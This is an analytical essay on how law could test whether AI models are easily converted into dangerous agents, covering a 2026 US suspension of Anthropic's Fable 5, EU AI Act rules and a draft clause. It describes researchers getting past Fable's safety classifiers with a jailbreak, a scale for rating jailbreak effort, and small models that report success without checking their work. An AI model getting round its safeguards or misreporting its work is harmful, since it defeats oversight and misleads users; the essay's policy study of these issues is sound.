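BIS has since addressed rented chips differently, by requiring a licence to export the hardware. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other places. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

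The November rule also ended the only American export control written specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, had created the control, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The control remained in the regulations until the November rule removed it eighteen months later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had restricted access to two models while declining to enforce its only rule about weights, even though someone with the weights could run a model without the provider's classifiers.

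Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the order, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented the company. The court therefore did not rule on whether remote use of a model is an export.

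### A grave bypass or a narrow one

Both sides agree that researchers at another company, which Anthropic identifies as Amazon, got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in the days after the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

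Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a much smaller problem. It reported that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company then ran the comparison that a convertibility test would need. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

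Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and the tasks they matched, whereas the government has not published the evaluation it relied on. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at this particular technique, which fits a narrow fault better than a general collapse of the safeguards. The public evidence therefore better supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained.

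Others might have obtained more than they did, though. Anthropic's answer is that it had set Fable's classifiers to block a wide band of requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would reach only that band and not the dangerous abilities. It also reported that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a broad range of harmful behaviour. That is good evidence that a full conversion was difficult, but it can't show that nobody would have managed one.

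Officials may have had another motive. The Washington Examiner reported that they were worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, part of the problem was diversion of the restricted form, which was unrelated to Fable's convertibility. That motive would fit the legal ground Lutnick chose, but not his decision to keep Fable off the market after letting Mythos return.

### What a published test would have had to specify

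A published test would at least have let the two sides argue about the same question. It would first have had to specify how skilled the person converting the tool is assumed to be. Amazon's researchers were specialists, like the government chemists who tested the resistant cold tablets. The test should assume a skilled converter in this case, because Lutnick's stated fear was foreign military intelligence. Britain's test for blank-firing guns assumes no special skill, so it would be too lenient here and would better suit a law aimed at ordinary fraudsters.

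Time is harder to specify for jailbreaks than it was for gun kits, because finding a jailbreak may take experts weeks, while reusing one posted online may take a minute. A test therefore needs separate limits for discovery and reuse. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, makes a similar distinction. It scores how much effort an attack takes once someone has the technique, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A test for models behind an API should also allow time for repair, since the provider can change the safeguards for every user at once. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to repair its safeguards before June 12.

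The most important part of a usable test is what the converted model must achieve before restrictions apply, for example working attacks on previously unknown flaws in several widely used programs. Rediscovering a few minor flaws would not count. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a law that restricted any model with a known bypass could cover the whole industry. In August, the senators asked for similar criteria that distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, flaws a company can fix, and abilities that create unacceptable risk.

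ATF's eight factors for gun kits don't include a comparison with products already available. An AI test needs one, because someone who wants help hacking will use whichever model provides it most easily. If Kimi K2.7 does the same job without a jailbreak, switching off Fable inconveniences its lawful users and barely slows an attacker. The House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models also had the ability that worried him, and Anthropic's scale scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools.

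If the baseline for comparison moves with each release, the permitted level of danger can rise gradually. If a regulator let each new model exceed the best available one by 10% on some measure of dangerous ability, the permitted level after ten releases would be about 2.6 times the original, though no single increase had looked alarming. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. It would also need the power to restrict older products, in case the comparison showed that they were too dangerous as well.

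Anthropic's scale also has no published cut-off points, so a regulator that adopted it unchanged would invite the objection that persuaded Judge O'Connor to strike down ATF's list of factors. BIS could publish firmer criteria. Mayer Brown notes that once the agency knows which technical parameters concern it, it could put them in a holding category on the export list, where every developer could read them.

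The June 2 executive order calls for a classified process to decide which models need scrutiny. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help people repeat it. But the government could keep the prompts and attack code secret while publishing its assumptions about the attacker's skill, the hours spent, the result and the baseline.

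## AI rules that already count modification

Neither provision that Lutnick cited against Anthropic's models mentions ease of conversion, but an earlier executive order did. Other AI rules also address modification. Some apply to a model as its developer sells it, some to the versions a customer could make by modifying it, and some only to a model that someone has already modified.

### "Could be easily modified"

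Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on their "dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of weights and works in a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). The model also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

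The definition therefore covered a model both as sold and as someone could modify it. Another sentence included models sold with safeguards against misuse. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, would presumably have had the same status under this order, regardless of how serious the jailbreak was.

However, the order didn't specify how easy the modification had to be and, unlike ATF's rule on gun kits, didn't mention time, cost or skill. It also left unclear what counts as modifying a model. It defined an "AI model" as one component of a larger system, and a harness changes the system without changing that component. Under a literal reading, retraining modifies a model but adding a harness doesn't. Arguably, though, a model that performs a dangerous task in a harness already "exhibits" that performance.

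These questions mattered little in practice, because the reporting duty used a simpler threshold. Until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequences. A model could therefore meet the definition without having to be reported. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has enough weights to meet the definition if someone could easily modify it for a dangerous task. But training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model of that size would reach 10^26 only after about 600 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The interim threshold would have left the model out however easy it was to modify.

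Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results, but they did not need a licence. A vague definition does less harm when it triggers a reporting requirement than when it can lead to a prison sentence, as in gun law.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His June 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models", which it treats as potential dual-use tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The process for choosing those models is classified, so outsiders may not learn whether ease of modification still counts.

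### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and others can integrate it into a variety of products. The European Commission's working test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and has an ability such as generating language. The definition covers what others could build with the model, but not how easily they could build it. Most competent language models meet the definition in the form in which they are sold, without further modification.

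Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. Some of these concern size and reach, such as how many weights and business users the model has. Another concerns evaluations of the model's capabilities, which can include its adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

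This is the closest the Act comes to judging a model by how well it would work as an agent. But "the tools it has access to" seems to describe the model as its provider offers it. A model sold only for chat would rate low on this criterion, even if a customer could connect it to a command line within an hour. "Adaptability" also covers what the model could learn to do. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But it sets no cut-off for autonomy or tools and doesn't say how to weigh the criteria, so on those points it is about as vague as ATF's eight factors. Companies are better protected than under ATF's factors, though, because the Commission has to designate a model under these criteria before the duties apply.

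The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models deals with harnesses more directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code has providers of systemic-risk models test them in ways that bring out what they can do, including with tools or scaffolding. A provider might test the model's answers to single questions and also observe it as part of an agent that pursues a goal over many steps. The provider must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model.

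Assessments under the code therefore cover what a model could do after a customer modifies it, even if the provider sells it only for chat. The code also requires a safety margin for later capability gains, which helps if someone writes a better harness after the test.

The code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code does create this presumption.

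### When a modifier becomes a provider

A customer who retrains a general-purpose model can become a provider too, and take on some of a provider's duties. This depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for retraining at more than one-third of the computing power that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's computing power, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for any other.

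The resulting duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold never applies to the original provider, whose later training counts as part of the same model's life cycle.

This rule covers models that someone has altered, and it measures the alteration by the computing power used for further training. Adding a harness involves no training, so it can't reach the threshold. Retraining rarely would either. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the threshold of a third of the original computing power would be enough to train on roughly 10 trillion more. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 300 million tokens, about 33,000 times fewer. A customer could remove a model's safeguards, or train it to act, without coming near the threshold.

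A convertibility test covers more products as conversion gets easier, whereas the one-third rule covers a converter only if the modification took an enormous amount of compute. The Commission sensibly reasons that someone who adds a little training did not create most of the model's abilities, and that thousands of small firms would otherwise have to produce a model provider's paperwork. But a modification that takes little compute can also be dangerous, and then the EU depends on the original provider having anticipated it.

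### A general model that screens job applicants

The Act's rules for AI systems depend mostly on a system's purpose, not on computing power. Suppose a recruitment firm licenses a general chat product, connects it to a harness that collects CVs, ranks the candidates and emails the rejections, and sells the result to employers. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through a similar case.

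The harness is legally irrelevant. Schnurr notes that the new purpose triggers provider status and that no technical change is necessary. The firm would be in the same position if its software only ranked the CVs and left the emails to a recruiter. It would also be a provider if it had built directly on the model instead of the chat product. According to the notes to Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

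Four parties then have duties:

| Party | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Document the model and respect copyright; for a systemic-risk model, also assess and reduce the risks | August 2, 2025 (2027 for models already on the market) |
| Seller of the chat product | Give the firm documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 |
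| Recruitment firm | Manage risks, check data, document the system, allow for human oversight and assess conformity before sale | December 2, 2027 |
| Employer using the system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it and tell applicants about it | December 2, 2027 |

The last three dates were originally August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

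The delay also creates an exemption for existing products. If the firm starts selling its system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type after that without complying, until it significantly changes the design. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Judge Dooley objected to a similar exemption for existing pistols in Connecticut. The exemption could be larger for software, since a firm can sell any number of copies of an old design. But AI products change often, and the amendment does not define a significant change, so the firm can't be sure whether replacing the model behind its harness would end the exemption.

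The seller of the chat product can avoid helping the firm by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. But it may still have a separate duty, because anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and access the provider will get. Schnurr points out that this duty has no such opt-out. The amendment exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but not those who publish general-purpose models. So the developers of a free harness would owe the recruitment firm nothing, while the publisher of an open-weight model might have to give it considerable information and access. This seems right, because little of an agent's skill comes from the harness.

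Draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026 would make it harder for providers to opt out of high-risk classification. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The seller of a general assistant could then be responsible for a high-risk system before any customer had altered it.

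Other cases are less clear. Personnel staff might use a general assistant to compare candidates, although their employer bought it for everyone and not specifically for hiring. An assistant with access to the company's files might also start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because it depends on somebody's decision to deploy them. He also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series he was writing in, and they would benefit from a narrow reading, but the Act's duties for providers are far too heavy for an office that bought a chat subscription.

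A harness matters more when someone adds it to a system that is already high-risk. A "substantial modification" of such a system requires a new conformity assessment. The term means a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that can have this effect, including agent scaffolding and external tools. The test compares an altered system with an approved one, so it can't work the same way for a general chat product, which never had a first assessment.

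### A convertibility test already in force

The July amendment also introduced something very close to a convertibility test. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design, training or features make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without "significant technical modification". A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Like American law on radio scanners, the ban depends on present function, design, ease of conversion and the user's intention.

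Order 14110 did not count safeguards in a company's favour, but this ban does. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. When someone reports misuse, the provider must correct it as far as is reasonable for that system, though the preamble notes that less may be possible after an open-source release. This approach suits AI better than the DEA's treatment of cold tablets, which did not count a product's resistance to conversion unless conversion was impossible.

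The ban doesn't define "significant", just as the order didn't define "easily". Retraining an image model might be a significant modification, but a cleverly worded request presumably isn't. The vagueness matters less here, because the forbidden output is specific and has almost no lawful use. A court can tell whether a conversion has succeeded. Under a law on agents, a court would have no such clear result to check for unless the law described one, and most of what agents do is lawful.

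The amended Act still does not define an agent. An annex now lists "agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology, but the annex only describes which systems a testing body is competent to assess.

### Rules that disregard the form of a model

California's and New York's AI laws do not specifically address the conversion of tools into agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, so training a model to act counts like any other training. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws place their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

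These laws set capability thresholds in the broad sense, using computing power as a proxy for ability. They apply to a model as its developer made it, whether the developer sells it as a chatbot or as an agent, so a seller can't avoid them by removing the harness. Applying them also doesn't require estimating a customer's skill, since the developer knows its own revenue and roughly how much computing power it used.

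The drawback of these laws is that they leave out everyone below their thresholds. Gardhouse and colleagues see the laws as shifting attention from the technology to the developer, which avoids some of the EU's problems with classification. But they warn that small companies can also build or deploy very capable agents. For example, a start-up that built a strong coding agent from Kimi K3 and a free harness would not become a large developer under either law.

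China has instead proposed to control agent technology by name. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US order of June 2026 restricted that kind of remote use. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

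Under these terms, the draft regulates technology as exported, not what a foreign buyer could turn it into. A Chinese company might need a licence to export an unpublished method for running agents, but a foreigner could combine an open-weight Chinese model with a free harness without Beijing's approval and end up with much the same agent. The list is not yet final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

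### Are models the wrong thing to regulate?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act has a deeper problem than its wording, because it regulates models and systems as fixed artifacts and assumes that authorities can identify their risks in advance and assign them to particular companies. An agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it has and what its owner permits it to do. When an owner gives an agent access to a new account, the danger may rise sharply while the model, the stated purpose and the legal duties stay the same.

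They illustrate this with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money at first. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices after Claude was given better models and a second agent as its supervisor. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had approved the system after the successful run would have learned little about how it would behave around different people.

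Responsibility is also spread across several parties. The companies that supply an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act reaches them mainly through contracts. Schnurr gives a related example from a hospital, where one system scores patients' risks before surgery and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the others were tested on the old scores and may now perform worse. The risk to patients has changed even though nobody has substantially modified any single system.

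Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to focus more on the environments where agents operate and to track how agents behave after release. They also note that contract law, tort law and financial regulation already govern many of those environments.

A defender of the Act could reply that it is less tied to fixed artifacts than this suggests. Its rules on a system's purpose still apply once a customer has the system, and the Code of Practice has developers test models inside agents. Only a few companies make the best models, and rules for those companies, unlike rules for owners, can take effect before anyone builds an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that some risks, such as the leaking of sensitive training data, are best dealt with in the model, because otherwise every firm downstream would have to build the same protection.

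The reply is convincing about what a model can do. It is much weaker about permissions, because no test of a model can show which bank account a customer will connect to it. Monitoring agents after release would help, but it takes staff. In late 2025 the EU's AI Office had about 125 people for all its work, including research policy and promoting AI for social good. METR, which has the narrower job of mostly testing the most advanced models for the dangers of agents, employed 30.

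## A convertibility test for AI models, and where it fails

A convertibility test for AI models would have to describe both the result the law restricts and the effort needed to reach it. Existing rules offer several ways to do that.

| Rule | Yardstick | Who must prove what | Exemption | Point of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on gun kits | Eight unweighted factors, including time, skill and tools | The government must show that conversion is fairly quick and easy | Raw material | Sale by makers and dealers |
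| California's ban on convertible pistols | A cross-shaped trigger bar, plus conversion with a switch and household tools | The state must show both | Pistols with a different, shielded bar; older dealer stock | Sale by licensed dealers |
| British law on imitation firearms | No special skill and only household tools | Prosecutors must show both; an owner can plead ignorance | Guns that need special skill or uncommon tools | Possession |
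| Missile export rules | 500 kg carried 300 km, with the best trade-off between the two | The exporter must work out the maximum | Software already in the public domain | Export licence |
| Encryption export rules | Whether a buyer can switch the function on without the maker | The exporter must classify the product and document its lock | Securely locked products | Export of the product or its key |
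| US rules on chemical mixtures | How easily someone can use the mixture or recover the listed chemical | Above a set concentration, the maker must show that neither is easy | Weak mixtures and approved ones | Registration and records of traders |
| EU ban on sexual-image systems | Foreseeable output without significant technical modification | The provider's safeguards must demonstrably work | Systems with adequate safeguards | Sale and use |

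The clearest of these rules specify in advance either the converter's skill and tools, as British law does, or the result, as the missile rules do. ATF's rule on gun kits specifies neither, which is largely why a Texas judge found it too vague. A rule for AI models could specify both and, like the missile rules, bar sellers from quoting only a flattering figure.

### A draft clause

Suppose a legislature wants to restrict agents that can do a few hours of skilled work unsupervised, along with any model that a customer can easily turn into one. It might write:

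1. This Act covers an AI model if a person of ordinary programming skill, starting from the product as sold, can make it complete at least half of the tasks on the official list without anyone approving individual steps.
2. The person may work for up to eight hours, use any publicly available software, and spend up to $500 on preparation and $20 on each task.
3. Every task on the list takes a skilled professional between one and four hours.
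4. If the person also uses another AI model, a task counts only if the other model fails it alone.

The numbers are illustrative. Eight hours matches the longest job that a court accepted in the machine-gun cases. The clause limits running costs separately because a factor copied from gun law would not cover them. The $20 limit would just cover a GPT-6 Astra run in the more expensive of the two harnesses priced earlier. To apply paragraph 1, a regulator could recruit several programmers who had never built an agent, much as ATF gave its gun kit to someone who had never seen one. The developer would run the test before release and submit the results, and the regulator could repeat the test.

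The official list determines which abilities matter under the law, as the noun "weapon" does in gun law. The examples below use software repair, for which results already exist.

### Four products

A chess engine can't read a bug report or write a command, so a tester couldn't use it to complete any of the listed tasks. Pairing the engine with a language model wouldn't change that, because paragraph 4 excludes whatever the language model could do alone. The engine stays outside the law, although it can play whole games at a superhuman level without anyone approving its moves. The clause would cover the engine if the listed tasks were chess games.

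Qwen3.8-27B, the small open-weight model, falls just outside the convertibility test. Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks came from the two top difficulty bands of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's annotators had judged that 42 would take a person one to four hours and the other three longer. Qwen did best in Claude Code, solving 19 of 43 scorable tasks and then 20 of 45 in a rerun, or about 44% each time. It solved almost 80% of tasks rated at under an hour, so a law that listed shorter tasks would have covered it.

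A model close to the threshold could pass the test once and fail it the next time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, just under half, and 23 in a rerun with nothing changed. With *n* tasks and a success rate near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), or about 15 percentage points for 45 tasks and 5 for 400. The official task list would therefore have to be long.

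An agent that completes "half of the tasks" may also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent isn't harmless just because its average success rate is low, since a converter could depend on it for the tasks it always completes.

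The clause would clearly cover a leading model with ordinary API access, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 37 of the 45 tasks (82%) in mini-SWE-agent. But if Anthropic offered the same model to outsiders only through a chat window and reliably blocked automated use, testers starting from that product might fail to turn it into an agent, in which case the clause would not apply.

The pure predictor is harder to assess because LawZero is still developing the Scientist AI. Suppose a tester uses the predictor to produce text one word at a time, querying it for the probability of each of 50 candidates for every word, and each query costs a hundredth of a cent. A task that needs 20,000 words of reasoning and commands would take a million queries and cost $100, five times the limit. The predictor would fall outside the clause until the price of a query dropped by 80% or somebody found a method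 that needed fewer queries.

If the tester instead used the predictor to choose among a free language model's commands, paragraph 4 would credit the predictor only with tasks that the language model fails alone. Once a free model could solve more than half of the list by itself, too few tasks would remain for any addition to reach the threshold. Paragraph 4 would then stop working unless the regulator kept adding harder tasks.

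### The collapse into a capability threshold

The main objection to the clause is that its words about effort have almost no effect on the models that matter most. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A convertibility test separates products only if some take more effort to convert than others.
2. Capable general models all take about the same effort to convert.
3. Among those models, the test therefore separates products by how well they perform once converted, which is what a capability threshold does.

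The first premise, that a convertibility test is useful only if it excludes some products, is hard to deny. ATF's rule distinguishes between a gun kit that takes 21 minutes to finish and an unformed block of metal. If every product on the market took 21 minutes, the word "readily" would exclude none of them.

The second premise holds for the seven models in Liu and Han's study, because the same free harness works with all of them. Deleting the limits of eight hours and $500 from the clause probably wouldn't change the result for any of the seven. Only the number of completed tasks separates Claude Opus 5.5 from Qwen3.8-27B.

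A converter can download a better free harness as easily as a worse one, which weakens the reply that some models depend much more on a good harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard where the best and worst harnesses for a single model were 19.4 points apart, nearly as far apart as the best and worst Claude models in a single harness. But the gap tends to shrink on repair tasks as models improve. Guo and colleagues collected published scores that ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

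Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, where elaborate harnesses helped the stronger models more. This could weaken the second premise if the better harnesses were hard to build, but they recovered most of the advantage by adding a few components to mini-SWE-agent. Once someone publishes such a harness, others can use it to convert models without repeating the work.

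The objection therefore succeeds for capable general models. The resulting capability threshold may still be worth having, because it measures what a model can do in a harness. Existing thresholds in California and New York measure computing power, which is a weaker guide to the abilities of a small model that its developer has trained well for agent tasks. The capability threshold would also cover a seller that offers an agent-trained model only for chat. But for capable general models, a legislature could just require a test in the best public harnesses. Wording about skill and hours would give companies more to dispute in court without changing which models the law covers.

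### Where effort still differs

The objection doesn't apply to every product. Pure predictors and models behind locked accounts can be very capable and still take real effort to convert into agents, so the clause's limits on time and money could determine whether it covers them.

A lock protects an ability only for a while, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the lag is similar for other agent work, anyone could download an open model with a locked model's abilities about half a year after the locked model's release. The seller would then keep its exemption for a lock that no longer restricted access to those abilities. But a lock on each new model still delays access to the abilities that regulators have had the least time to study,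 so this isn't a reason to refuse the exemption.

Weak models also differ in how much effort they take to convert into agents, and that effort can change quickly. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a free harness of about 12,000 lines for models small enough to run on a laptop. Such models often stop with files missing, repeat an action until time runs out, or report success without checking their work. The harness checks the working folder and does not let the model finish if required files are missing or tests fail.

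Wang and Huang ran a Gemma model of about two billion weights on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data and fixing a bug. It scored 0.821 out of 1 in the Mingbird harness and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. A second small model, from the Qwen family, scored 0.779 in Mingbird and at most 0.239 in the others. Prompting the models to check their work did not close the gap. Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the tasks, which may have favoured Mingbird, although it also came first or tied for first in each part of an outside benchmark.

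Few people could write 12,000 lines of working code in eight hours, but anyone can download them in minutes. A small model could therefore come under the clause when a stranger publishes a harness, even if its developer has done nothing. British owners of blank-firing guns were in a similar position when police tests showed that their guns were readily convertible. A fair law would give developers notice and time to respond, but developers who had already published the weights could do little in that time.

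Work that needs real accounts is a different kind of exception, because getting the accounts takes about the same extra effort whichever model is converted. A test based on that effort would distinguish between kinds of agent but not kinds of model, so it supports rules about accounts and actions more than rules about models.

### Degrees of agency

The clause also depends on people being able to tell when they have made an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its example, a user asks for an explanation of how generative AI has affected the US economy, and the model, its tools and the computer stay the same while the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report when asked. As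 a collaborator, the user edits a plan with the agent and they divide the work. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and findings when the agent asks, and the agent does the work.

The clause clearly excludes help to an operator and includes the work of an agent that only consults its user. Whether it covers collaboration is uncertain, because the user may do some tasks and take over others. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that runs in the background all day but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. One that can use many tools but keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

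Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model, separately from intelligence. They suggest three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

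Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, would estimate each quantity. The same technique would provide "agency sliders", which push that activity in a chosen direction, for example to make the model more or less persistent. Regulators could then set stricter limits on agency for models used in hospitals than for those used as research assistants, and a maximum for all models.

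If they worked, Boddy and Joseph's sliders would suit a law on agents better than a simple division between tool and agent. But Boddy and Joseph present no experiments and say their approach still needs testing across different kinds of agent. Convertibility would also remain a problem, because anyone with the weights could turn the sliders back up.

The lack of a natural boundary weakens the clause less than it might seem, because a law can draw a precise line through something that varies by degrees. The export exemption for thermal cameras, for example, draws one at nine frames a second. To test a model, the regulator can give it a task, allow no human input until the end and inspect the result. A seller gains nothing by adding a nominal approval button to its own product, because the test is what a customer can make the model do without one.

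### A moving yardstick

A test with a fixed task length soon covers many more models. METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the time human experts take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The clause roughly requires a horizon of one to four hours in software repair.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading horizon would grow about 100-fold in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law.

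A regulator could raise the threshold at the same rate, but multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for these systems hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed fairly steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Quadrupling a threshold from five minutes to 20 would exclude few models, but quadrupling it from one hour to four might exclude many.

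The measurements are also imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at four hours might then have a true horizon of 1.7 or 9.2 hours. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters mostly need the growth rate, but a court deciding whether the law covers a model would need that model's own figure.

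Test-makers have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described the relevant capabilities in the title as "getting harder to measure".

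A legislature doesn't have to raise the threshold as the best models improve, however. If an agent that works unsupervised for four hours is dangerous enough to restrict, it doesn't become safe because a competitor's agent can work for a week. A fixed threshold would cover more models each year, but the regulator could keep the threshold and ease the duties on models that had proved manageable. A fixed threshold would also avoid the range where measurements are worst.

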